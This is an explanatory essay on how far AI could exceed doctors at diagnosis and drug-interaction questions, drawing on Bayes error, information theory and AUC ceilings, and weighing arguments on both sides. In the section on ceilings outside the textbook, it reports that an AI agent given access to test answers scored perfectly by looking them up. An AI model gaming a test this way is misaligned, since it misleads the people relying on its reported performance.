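# Limits of intelligence on problems with definite answers: how far AI could surpass doctors at diagnosis, drug interactions and similar tasks

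## The question, and how evidence limits accuracy

A definite-answer problem is a question with a correct answer against which someone can mark a response, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Medicine has many of them, such as whether a woman with chest pain is having a heart attack, or whether a particular antibiotic would raise the risk of serious bleeding in a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors get some of these questions wrong. AI systems now answer them too, and the question is how much more accurate than a good doctor a much more capable reasoner could be.

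Some people think AI would improve only slightly on doctors, because the evidence in a case limits what anyone can conclude from it, and because pooling and cross-correlating more data brings diminishing returns. Others think there may well be a limit, but that human experts work far below it. Both views depend on the best accuracy the evidence allows and the accuracy doctors actually reach, and people often argue about one quantity while thinking of the other.

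Some of the confusion comes from the word "smarter", which could mean that a doctor has better inference, more knowledge or a greater ability to obtain new evidence. Better inference means drawing sounder conclusions from the same facts, for instance by correctly weighing the woman's age, her description of the pain and her heart tracing. More knowledge might mean knowing that a particular antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin in the liver. Obtaining new evidence requires action, such as ordering a blood test for heart muscle damage or checking how fast the man's blood clots a few days into the antibiotic course.

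Evidence here means all the findings, test results, records and general medical knowledge available to the reasoner in a case. In the drug example, if the reference books list the interaction, a doctor who has forgotten it has failed to use available evidence, and better recall would fix the mistake. If nobody has discovered the interaction, better recall won't help. Somebody has to infer it from known chemistry or gather new evidence by studying patients who took both drugs.

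### Two diseases that look the same

Suppose two diseases produce exactly the same symptoms, and 70% of patients with those symptoms have disease A while 30% have disease B. Nothing in the history, the examination or the records distinguishes the two groups. The best anyone can do is answer "A" for every patient, which is right for 70% of them. That 70% is the ceiling, the best accuracy any reasoner, however skilled, could reach with the given evidence. The other 30% is the irreducible error, which remains at the ceiling because the same evidence is compatible with more than one answer.

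A doctor can do worse than the ceiling. One who names B in one patient out of every eight, on hunches unrelated to who has B, will be right 65% of the time. One who tries to match the frequencies, saying "A" for 70% of patients and "B" for 30% without being able to tell them apart, will be right only 58% of the time. Better reasoning can add only the difference between a doctor's actual accuracy and the ceiling, which we call the gap to the ceiling. For the doctor at 65%, this gap is 5 percentage points.

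Now add a test for disease A. Two numbers describe such a test. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Let both be 90%. For 100 patients the results come out like this:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Disease B | 3 | 27 | 30 |

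A doctor who follows the test is right about 63 + 27 = 90 patients, so the highest possible accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. The doctor at 65% could therefore gain 5 percentage points by thinking alone and 25 by also using the test. Compared with always answering A, following the test gives 27 people with disease B the right diagnosis but seven people with disease A the wrong one.

A second test of the same quality would raise the ceiling to 93.6%, and a third to 97.2%, provided that the tests' errors are independent. Real tests often fail on the same patients for the same reason, and then extra tests add less. How much a test helps also depends on how common each disease is. If disease A accounted for 95% of the patients instead of 70%, a single test of this quality would not raise the ceiling at all, because A would still be about twice as likely as B after a negative result, and the best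 answer would be "A" for every patient.

Statisticians call the irreducible error the Bayes error. For a yes-or-no question it has a simple formula, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) takes as its starting point. Let r be the probability that a patient has the disease, given the evidence. The best answer is whichever is more likely, so the chance of error for that patient is the smaller of r and 1 − r. The Bayes error is the average of these chances over all patients. In the example, a positive result leaves about a 5% chance of error and a negative result about 21%. Weighted by the 66 positive and 34 negative results, these average 10%.

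### Ceilings outside the textbook

The formula requires the true probabilities, which people rarely have in practice (*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, 2025). In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building simulated worlds in which they set every probability. In one of them, an imaginary committee accepts or rejects research papers based on eight factors, such as novelty and technical validity, plus a random adjustment that is always hidden. The committee accepts about 24% of papers, so a reasoner who knew nothing about a paper and always answered "reject" would be wrong about 24% of the time. The lowest possible error rate is 3.4% when all eight factors are known, 9.1% when novelty is hidden, and 10.9% when technical validity is hidden too.

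Disclosing the missing factors would cut the error from 10.9% to 3.4%, and the rest comes from the random adjustment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "irreducible error" only for this second kind, the error due to randomness in the phenomenon itself. A broader definition, which counts the whole 10.9% as irreducible until more evidence arrives, suits medicine better because doctors can order tests. But the two senses are easy to confuse. A doctor who does as well as anyone could with a given chart may still be much less accurate than a better chart would allow.

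Dai and colleagues also measured how close actual methods came to the ceiling. They tested a standard statistical technique and an AI agent that writes prediction programs, giving each 50 past decisions to learn from. In the peer-review world, and in another that simulated companies defaulting on their debts, the methods fell furthest short in the versions with the least irreducible error. Fifty examples are few for learning to weigh eight factors, so the shortfall probably reflects scarce data more than poor reasoning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people or machines do well on a problem just because the evidence nearly settles it.

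With real data, researchers have to estimate the ceiling on accuracy, and the estimate can be badly off. Ushio and colleagues describe a case involving a collection of very small photographs. Around 50 people had labelled each picture, and the estimate treated their disagreement as a measure of how uncertain the picture's content was. Yet an image-recognition model made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the people having judged shrunken copies, whereas the official labels were based on the pictures before shrinking, so the disagreement reflected the trouble people have with tiny pictures.

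In medicine too, if five specialists split three to two over a scan, this shows that the scan is ambiguous to them, not that it would be ambiguous to anyone or that about 60% accuracy is the best possible. The reference answer may also be wrong, because a biopsy can miss the tumour and a panel can agree on a mistake. A perfect reasoner would then be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* lists mislabelled cases and noisy measurements among the reasons why a dataset may put a limit on accuracy that no method can overcome.

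A score above a correctly calculated ceiling is suspect for much the same reason. When Dai and colleagues gave their AI agent access to the test answers, its programs could get a perfect score, often by looking the answers up, on a task where no honest method could. The same programs scored below the ceiling when they were marked against the true probabilities.

### Why thinking harder adds no information

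The ceiling in the two-disease example may look like an artefact of a contrived case. In fact it is an instance of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality: whatever a reasoner does with the evidence, the result cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence did. In symbols,

I(D; g(E)) ≤ I(D; E)

where D is the disease, E is the evidence and g is any procedure at all for turning the evidence into a conclusion. The quantity I(D; E), the mutual information, is the average amount by which learning E reduces uncertainty about D.

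*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017), a set of lecture notes, explains mutual information with a playing card. Somebody draws a card and asks for its suit. The four suits are equally likely, so there are two bits of uncertainty. Learning that the card is red leaves two suits and one bit of uncertainty, so the colour carried one bit of information about the suit. Learning that the card is a seven leaves all four suits equally likely, so it carries no information about the suit. In the two-disease example, the test reduces the uncertainty from about 0.88 bits to an average of about 0.43 bits.

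Evidence is worth at least as much as a conclusion drawn from it. Anyone who has the evidence can compute the conclusion, so the evidence alone is worth as much as the two together, and the two together are worth at least as much as the conclusion alone. Chodrow also proves that additional evidence never increases uncertainty on average. A reasoner can always ignore a useless test. The seven patients whom the test misled do not contradict this theorem, because it concerns the average over everyone tested.

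Rereading the chart, deliberating for another hour and running a larger computer on the same chart are all choices of g, and the inequality covers them all. Comparing the chart with a million others is different because those charts are new evidence. How much they add depends on the learning curve, which relates a method's error to the amount of data it has learned from.

The theorem leaves a large gap, though, in any argument that clever machines could do little better than people. It limits what the best possible use of the evidence could achieve, and nobody is guaranteed to come close to that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. By the formula's measure, the encrypted text may hold everything about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a person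 reading it learns almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a definition. They take the set of prediction methods a reasoner is able to use and measure how much better the set's best prediction of the answer is with the evidence than without it. That improvement is the information usable by that reasoner. If the set contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information, and the data-processing inequality holds. For a restricted set, the inequality can fail. Decrypting a message, for example, raises the information usable by a human reader from roughly zero to a great deal. Their second example, image recognition, is closer to medicine. Processing cannot add to the information that pixels hold about what an image shows, yet image-recognition systems work by turning pixels into features from which the answer is much easier to predict.

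*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in physics, concludes more generally that an observer with limited computing power may be unable to extract information that is present in the data, and that this matters a great deal. Every doctor is such an observer. The inequality proves that a ceiling exists, so those who expect little from greater intelligence are right about that much. Only measurement can show whether a doctor reading a long chart is in the position of the sensible diagnostician at 70% or of someone staring at a cipher.

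### A perfect predictor with an imperfect score

Medical researchers report the AUC ("area under the curve") more often than accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a risk score ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The curve plots sensitivity against specificity for every threshold above which a risk score could count as positive. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) gives a more intuitive way to get the same number, which is to repeatedly draw one patient and one healthy person until the proportion of pairs the score ranks correctly settles down.

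AUC also has a ceiling, so a predictor with an AUC of 0.83 may have less room to improve than it appears. Clémençon and colleagues showed in 2008 that no score ranks people better than their true probability of having the disease, a result recounted in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026). The ceiling is therefore the AUC a predictor would have if it ranked people by their exact risk.

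Suppose the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that as many people have a risk near 10% as near 50% or 90%. Half of all these people have the disease. High risks are more common among them: the density of people with risk r is 2r among the sick and 2(1 − r) among the healthy. Take a healthy person whose risk is r. The chance that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher risk is the integral of 2x from r to 1, which is 1 − r². Averaging over all healthy people gives

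AUC = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − r)(1 − r²) dr = 2(1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4) = 5/6

or about 0.83. The accuracy follows from the earlier formula. The predictor answers "yes" whenever the risk is above one half and is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. Over an even spread that averages one quarter, so the accuracy is 75%. No reasoner of any intelligence could beat 5/6 or 75% with that evidence.

The limit depends on how risks are spread. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, shows that when risks are spread evenly over a width w around a mean m, a perfect predictor's AUC is 1/2 + w/(12m(1 − m)). If everyone's risk lies between 0 and 20%, that AUC drops to 0.69. The predictor's accuracy rises to 90%, because the best answer is "no" for everybody and nine people in ten are healthy. Either figure alone could mislead a reader, since the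 AUC makes a perfect predictor look mediocre and the accuracy makes it look excellent even though always answering "no" would be just as accurate.

van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, checked such cases by simulation. He gave each of 100,000 imaginary people a risk, let chance decide who fell ill in exact accordance with it, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. With evenly spread risks the perfectly accurate score had an AUC of 0.83, as the calculation predicts. With risks in a bell shape around one half it had 0.67, a value that researchers often label poor. With risks bunched near 0 and 1 it reached 0.93.

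Van Dalen is mainly concerned with predicting future events, such as a stroke in the next ten years. He thinks it very unlikely that more data could ever separate people who are certain to have one from people who are certain not to. Diagnosis differs in that the patient already has the disease or does not, and intermediate risks arise because some evidence is missing. A good test can push those risks towards 0 or 1. So for a diagnostic problem, an AUC stuck at 0.83 may be a reason to look for a better test, even when better reasoning could not raise it.

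### What counts as a large margin

Suppose a good doctor diagnoses 90% of a set of cases correctly and a machine diagnoses 99% correctly. The machine's accuracy is 9 percentage points higher, so it is right only 10% more often. It also makes 90% fewer errors, which among 10,000 patients means 100 wrong diagnoses instead of 1,000. Whether the margin is large depends on the measure, and no single measure is the correct one. The number of errors is probably closest to what patients care about.

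The same 9-point gain removes a much smaller share of errors when accuracy starts lower. Going from 50% to 59% removes fewer than one in five. So two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether AI will beat doctors "by a large margin", because one looks at the difference in accuracy and the other at the ratio of error rates.

When the doctor in the two-disease example improves from 65% to 70% accuracy, only one error in seven disappears, but the doctor has reached the ceiling and better reasoning cannot raise accuracy further. Going from 90% to 99%, which removes nine errors in ten, is possible only where the ceiling is at least 99%. So anyone who predicts that AI will remove nine in ten diagnostic errors is also assuming either that the existing evidence already settles nearly all of those cases or that the AI will obtain more evidence.

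All of these measures count every error equally, though some errors do far more harm than others. If disease A is 70% likely and clears up by itself, while disease B is 30% likely and kills within a week without treatment, it may be sensible to treat every patient for B. A reasoner with the highest accuracy the evidence allows could therefore save fewer lives than a less accurate one that weighed the consequences properly.

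### Self-contained and evidence-limited problems

Nothing limits accuracy to below 100% on some problems with definite answers. Such a problem is self-contained, meaning that its statement includes everything needed to find the answer, as when asking whether White can force checkmate in three moves from a given chess position. Other problems are evidence-limited. They have a definite answer, but the available evidence isn't enough to determine it, as when a doctor must decide which of two look-alike diseases a patient has.

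The statement of a self-contained problem contains all the information there is about the answer, so every error is the reasoner's own. The data-processing inequality still holds but does not limit accuracy, though finding the answer may still take enormous labour. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from the rules and a learning procedure, saw no human games, and learned to play better than any person. Mathematicians likewise derive new knowledge from axioms without making any observations. By the classical measures, neither has gained information, and Finzi and colleagues think this plainly misses the point. They propose measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reasoner with limited computing power can extract from data.

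Superhuman chess therefore shows how far human reasoning can fall short when perfect accuracy is possible, but not how accurate a diagnosis of chest pain could be. Medicine includes both kinds of problem, and the same question can be of either kind. The drug question is nearly self-contained when its answer follows from recorded facts about how the liver breaks down each drug, so a doctor who gets it wrong has made an error of reasoning or recall. It becomes evidence-limited when the answer depends on how quickly this man's liver works and nobody has measured that.

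## The case that little room is left above good human performance

A ceiling on accuracy tells us nothing about how close doctors are to it. People who expect little from a far more intelligent system therefore need a further claim, that good doctors have nearly reached the ceiling already. Various writers have defended parts of this position, though none of them applies the whole of it to diagnosis and drug interactions. The following argument is a reconstruction that joins the parts together:

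1. The answer is fixed. A patient either has a blood clot in the lung or does not, and no amount of intelligence can do better than to say which.
2. The evidence about each patient is limited. It consists of a history, an examination, some test results and whatever medicine knows about similar people.
3. Trained doctors with reference books, software and colleagues already use most of that evidence.
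4. Collecting more data and cross-correlating it turns up ever weaker associations, because people found the strong ones first.
5. A far more intelligent reasoner would therefore gain little.

### A fixed answer and limited evidence

When a problem has a definite answer, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so nobody could beat a doctor who diagnoses correctly 90% of the time by more than 10 percentage points. Chess ratings, by contrast, have no fixed maximum. Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gave ratings of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. By the standard formula, Carlsen could expect less than 2% of the points in a match against Stockfish.

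Medical writers often stress how limited the evidence is. *Predictive analytics*, a 2019 article on acute care, warns that no algorithm or computing power can extract information that the data does not contain. *A cardiologist's guide to machine learning in cardiovascular disease prognosis prediction* (2023) adds that even a perfect model is limited by how strongly its variables are actually related to the outcome. *From hype to reality* (2018) notes that health records follow a patient for years but omit most molecular detail, while a genome has that detail but doesn't show how the patient's condition changed. The article recommends combining such sources, so the limits of one source need not apply to the combination.

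Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020) come closest to making the whole argument about medicine in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*. They compare health to a roll of two dice. We know that seven is the most likely total and can calculate the odds of the others, but we still don't know what the next roll will be. They think most health events are like this, so we can't predict with certainty what will happen to one person, even with more data or a more complex model.

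The comparison with dice suits their main examples, a person's risk of a stroke and response to a treatment, because those outcomes are still to come. It suits diagnosis less well, because the patient already has the condition and a test may reveal it. Wilkinson and colleagues also attribute the problem to our limited understanding of biology, which is different from chance. A stroke, unlike a fair roll of the dice, would presumably become easier to predict if we understood the body better.

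On diagnosis, they mainly complain that the evidence is poor. They cite a review of 82 studies that used AI to detect diseases in medical images. Only 20 tested the AI on a separate group of patients, and only 14 compared its results on that group with those of health professionals. This was a good reason in 2020 to doubt that AI had beaten doctors, but it is not evidence that doctors are close to the best possible performance.

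### Whether doctors already use the evidence

The claim that doctors use most of the available evidence has the least direct support. Wilkinson and colleagues report that large sets of molecular measurements may add little to a prediction that already includes all the relevant clinical facts. If so, the facts doctors ordinarily collect are enough to predict most of what can currently be predicted, although a doctor might still collect the right facts and weigh them badly.

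In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected an infection. A fair test of whether software can find more in a chart than doctors do must therefore exclude the doctors' own conclusions.

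For drug interactions, the case can draw on AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, which describes ceilings on what intelligence can achieve in some domains. According to the essay, even a superintelligence might hardly beat people at a task, either because the task is so easy that people do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well.

Greater intelligence could add little to the detection of drug interactions. If reference books list an interaction, a simple program will find it, and a genius with the same books could do no better. If nobody has recorded the interaction, it may be discovered only after people have taken both drugs. This argument holds only if few unlisted interactions can be inferred from known chemistry or existing hospital records.

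### More data and weaker associations

The essay in Understanding AI illustrates diminishing returns with a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 would teach her little because they would mostly repeat what she knows. The essay predicts that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. This argument is persuasive about rereading the medical literature, but less so about patients' records, which contain facts that nobody has yet summarised in a textbook.

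Records that cover more people have a different effect from records that describe each person in more detail. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), a paper about predicting outcomes such as school grades, explains the difference. Adding people reduces the error from having too few examples to learn from, but not irreducible error, which even the best possible model would make with the same facts about each person. Adding facts about each person reduces irreducible error but can make learning harder.

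Learning gets harder because the number of kinds of patient doubles with each yes-or-no characteristic. With 33 characteristics there are 2³³ possible combinations, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. *If things were simple, word would have gotten around* (2024), an article about paediatric research, concludes that there are not enough people in the world to provide a comparison group for every patient. It adds that people and their surroundings keep changing, so even a perfect study starts to go out of date when it ends.

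Still, neither doctors nor statistical methods need an exact match. They learn from patients who are alike in the ways that seem to matter, and ignore other differences. The calculation rules out a simple search for identical patients, but it doesn't show how much a better choice of characteristics could achieve, and greater intelligence might help with that choice. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* (2021) criticizes how often people choose the data for a machine-learning system without first trying to understand the structure of what they are studying.

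### Chess as an exception

Narayanan and Kapoor think that games have given people the wrong idea of how far machines could surpass us. They expect relatively few real mental tasks on which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. They attribute the difference to speed. A chess program calculates so fast that a person working with one can hardly do better than accept its moves, but most work doesn't require fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest. They believe that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit.

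They name two such areas, both outside medicine: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have since begun to test both predictions. They expect a limit because the events themselves are random, a reason that applies better to predicting a stroke than to recognising one.

They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, particularly people who work in teams and have simple automated tools. The medical equivalent would be a group of specialists with time to confer, good reference works and a program that checks for drug interactions. Most patients see one doctor, often briefly, and AI could be far more accurate than that doctor even if it could hardly improve on the specialists.

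The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. By that standard people could hardly do worse than the AI, since they could always copy its answer. The prediction about forecasting is more informative because it allows people only simple tools. Even there, they admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as overconfidence. In diagnosis, the size of that allowance could decide whether they are right.

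### An upper limit to intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet has a more general reason for expecting a limit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he sought a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between machines and people. In posts from March 2026, reproduced on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point any improvement is marginal. He grants that even smart people are not quite at the optimum.

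Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), a reply to Chollet, explains that the ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Someone who grasps a rule from three examples has a better ratio than someone who needs 300. The theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so nobody can run it and compare its results with a doctor's.

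Towell mentions, in Chollet's favour, a reasoning test that Chollet designed called ARC, on which people score about 85% and AI systems scored much lower. The best AI systems have since matched the human score. This doesn't prove that they learn more efficiently than people, because they learned from far more data than any person ever sees. But it removes one reason to think that people are uniquely close to the optimum.

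Chollet also grants that machines will be faster and have unlimited memory, but thinks people can mostly get these advantages from tools. Towell objects that a person with 500 variables in a notebook can still relate only about seven of them at a time. So Chollet's point seems stronger for looking up whether two drugs interact than for interpreting 20 abnormal test results that all affect one another.

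Smith himself, writing in July 2026, suggests why intelligence might have a limit. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, then even an infinitely advanced model can extract only what the data contains, and people can measure only so much of the world. (He also mentions chaos, which magnifies small measurement errors.) The argument about data is close to the data-processing inequality in everyday language and, like the inequality, doesn't show how much of the information people already extract.

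Smith went further in an earlier post, suggesting that people might be close to the theoretical maximum at a few specialised skills, including finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. Diagnosing a patient from a short history is a task of that kind, so if Smith is right, doctors may have little room to improve. He presents this as a possibility, not as something anyone has measured. He also thinks nature may contain regularities that a computer could use but that are too diffuse for one person to grasp or for colleagues to explain to each other. If human diseases follow such regularities, doctors are missing evidence already in their files.

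Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who writes that a smarter reasoner fills in the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". Sosin expects the largest gains in fields such as coding and mathematics, where the gaps are well behaved and people can check the results. But diagnosis often involves such a gap too, since the doctor knows the symptoms and test results and has to work out the disease.

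### Experiments on living bodies

The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, makes the separate argument that intelligence cannot substitute for evidence that does not exist yet. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how the human body works by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Scientists have to do experiments, which produce contradictory results and require more experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

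Simulations would help less than one might hope. Kelly points out that a simulation runs faster than the body only because it leaves something out, and someone then has to check it against real bodies, which respond at their own pace. He does expect AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to make it instant.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) applies similar reasoning to drugs. A drug's effect depends on how the whole body, with its many feedbacks, behaves over time. Even someone who knew every molecular rule often could not deduce that effect, and the most efficient way to learn it would be to run a trial. The combined effect of two drugs would presumably be even harder to deduce. Narayanan and Kapoor add a social limit, since societies probably will not, and in their view should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

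Kelly's argument is about how scarce evidence is, which is a separate question from how well doctors use it. Even if doctors misread half the charts in front of them, Kelly would still be right that curing cancer takes experiments. More experiments would relieve a shortage of evidence, while better reasoning would help doctors who misread what they have. Kelly's argument is strongest for a drug interaction that nobody has recorded. It is much weaker for a patient with a disease that every textbook describes, because the slow experiments are finished and a blood test may take only an hour.

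Kelly comes closer to the claim about doctors when he asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. He argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so reason is probably finite too. But even if reason is finite, humans could still be far below the limit, just as runners are far below the speed of light.

### The factual claims behind the view

The view that greater intelligence would gain little depends on several claims about medicine as it is now. Each may hold for some tasks and fail for others, and wherever one fails, a better reasoner may have room to improve on doctors:

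- Most wrong diagnoses happen because the evidence was insufficient, and not because the doctor overlooked or misjudged something in it.
- When AI systems and good doctors with their usual tools receive the same cases, the AI systems are at most slightly more accurate.
- Scans, heart tracings and records contain little useful information that doctors fail to read. *Redefining the research hospital* (2019) disputes this. It points out that a routine brain scan contains hundreds of thousands of variables, and argues that medicine had long lacked the mathematical and computing methods to use such detail.
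- As data accumulates, accuracy levels off close to what good doctors already achieve, and new kinds of measurement add little to the ordinary clinical facts.
- Reference works already list most of the dangerous drug interactions, and nobody could find many of the others without observing new patients.
- Doctors already order roughly the right tests, so a more intelligent choice of tests would not produce much better evidence at an acceptable cost and risk.

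## The case that human experts are far below the limit

People who expect a lot from greater intelligence can accept that evidence limits accuracy and still hold that doctors work well below that limit, or that a better reasoner would raise it by gathering better evidence. They have four main arguments, and each could succeed even if the others failed. Most of the people who made these arguments were thinking about scientific discovery or AI's power in the world, so applying them to diagnosis takes an extra step.

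### Having a limit and being near it

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala points out that limits on prediction do not imply that people are close to those limits. He is responding to the argument that greater intelligence would achieve little more because the world is unpredictable. He accepts that weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, because small measurement errors grow, and that for many predictions a longer horizon requires exponentially more measurements.

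He also gives a reason to think that people are not close to the limit, which is that the constraints on the human brain have little to do with how useful thinking is. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain uses a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and wiring fills a growing share of a larger brain. It would be a coincidence if these constraints stopped us at the very point where more intelligence ceases to help. Chollet's ball, in the comparison that Noahpinion reproduced, may have a perfect shape, but these constraints give no reason to expect that we have nearly reached it. Sotala concedes that returns probably do diminish sharply at some point, and that nobody knows where that point is.

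This argument is about human brains, but doctors also have instruments, textbooks and the results of many experiments. With that help, the profession could come close to the limit on a particular task even if human intelligence in general is mediocre.

Sotala also looks for signs that returns level off near the top of the human range, and finds none. He compares the top and bottom quarters of a group from a long-running American study of talented young people, all of them in the top 1% for ability. Later, 3% of the top quarter gained tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. But tenure and similar prizes are competitive, so a small difference in ability can decide who gets them. A test with definite answers might show a much smaller difference between the same people.

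His evidence from forecasting is closer to diagnosis, because later events settled each question. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events, the organisers scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, while the others scored 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. So most forecasters were well short of the accuracy the evidence allowed, in a field where Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to be near the limit. But since the superforecasters were human, the result is better evidence of the gap between typical and excellent people than of the gap between excellent people and the ceiling.

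Sotala describes two conditions under which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that expert intuition deserves trust. The field must have stable relationships between observable cues and outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They thought medicine met the first condition fairly well. That supports both sides, because it means doctors can become very good and there is a lot to learn from the cues. The second condition may often fail, because a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it.

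Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes Sotala's point much further. It is set on an Earth where one person in a thousand is as clever as Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and over about seven weeks they form a pattern of about four million bits. Scientists notice which groups of bits resemble each other and eventually infer that the pattern is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second picture shows that some of the objects have moved. Physicists start to work out the laws of motion, and by the fifth picture almost nothing surprises them.

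Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He agrees that data can support only so many conclusions, since each additional bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But he objects that people assume a bound must be of a familiar size, when even the power of a supernova is bounded.

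By this rule, ten yes-or-no findings could in principle pick out one disease from 1,000 equally likely ones, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A patient's chart contains far more than ten bits, but many of them repeat each other or have nothing to do with the disease, and Yudkowsky grants that such bits add nothing. The physicists in his story also have an easier problem than doctors do, because they receive a clean signal from a world with simple laws, while measurements of patients are noisy and bodies are complex. The story helps readers imagine how much a reasoner might learn from little data, but it is fiction and gives no evidence about how much doctors miss.

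### What one doctor can know

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argued in an interview with Ben Lazarus, *The godfather of AI* (2023), that a machine could draw on far more cases than any human doctor. He said a patient with a rare condition is lucky to find a doctor who has seen even one case. He then imagined "a doctor who'd seen 100 million patients", including dozens with that condition. A machine could gain that much experience because thousands of copies can share what each one learns immediately, whereas people learn from each other slowly.

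Hinton's doctor need not be better at inference than an ordinary one, but knows more. Other patients' records are evidence, so this doctor has a higher ceiling than a colleague who has never seen the disease. The claim that more data turns up only weak associations is plausible for common diseases, which doctors have studied for generations, but less so for rare ones, where even the strong associations may be unknown because nobody has looked at enough cases together.

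Broad knowledge is most useful at the start of a case, when someone has to think of the possible diagnoses. Medicine already pools its experience, since doctors publish unusual cases and specialists spend careers on diseases that a family doctor may never see. But a doctor has to suspect a disease before looking it up or finding the right specialist. If a woman comes in tired and aching because of a metabolic disorder her doctor has never heard of, the doctor won't know to read about it.

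King and Nori (2025), who work at Microsoft AI, make a similar case in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Family doctors know a little about many conditions and specialists know a lot about a few, so they argue that no single physician could cover the range of difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They think AI can have both breadth and depth. Their system did far better on such cases than a group of experienced doctors, who had to work without colleagues or textbooks.

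That condition matters a great deal, because sceptics assume doctors have this help. King and Nori also say their system still needs testing on everyday complaints. Encyclopaedic knowledge should help much less with those, since any family doctor has seen hundreds of sore throats.

### Small advantages over many decisions

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies to an argument from computational complexity. Many problems get so much harder as they grow that even a huge increase in computing power lets a machine solve only slightly larger ones. Critics infer that a very intelligent machine would do only slightly better than people, earn only slightly greater rewards and so make little difference to the world. Gwern disputes each of these inferences. In his parable, a worm with 302 neurons correctly observes that mazes get exponentially harder with size, but wrongly concludes that a bigger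 brain would hardly be worth having.

The most important question for medicine is whether a small advantage has only small consequences. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak, with a rating of 2882, to a 2016 chess program rated 3358. By the standard formula, the program would score about 94% in single games. It would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win at least three games.

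Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time and a machine 91%. In a match with enough cases, the machine would almost certainly beat the doctor, but 9% of its patients would still have the wrong diagnosis. Across 10,000 patients, it would make about 100 more correct diagnoses than the doctor, and this advantage would grow only in proportion to the number of patients.

A small advantage in accuracy can grow quickly within the care of one patient. Suppose that someone with a complicated illness needs ten correct decisions in a row, that any mistake spoils the result, and that mistakes are independent of each other. A doctor who makes each decision correctly 95% of the time gets all ten right about 60% of the time. A machine that is right 99% of the time gets all ten right about 90% of the time, so an advantage of 4 percentage points on each decision becomes one of about 30 points over all ten.

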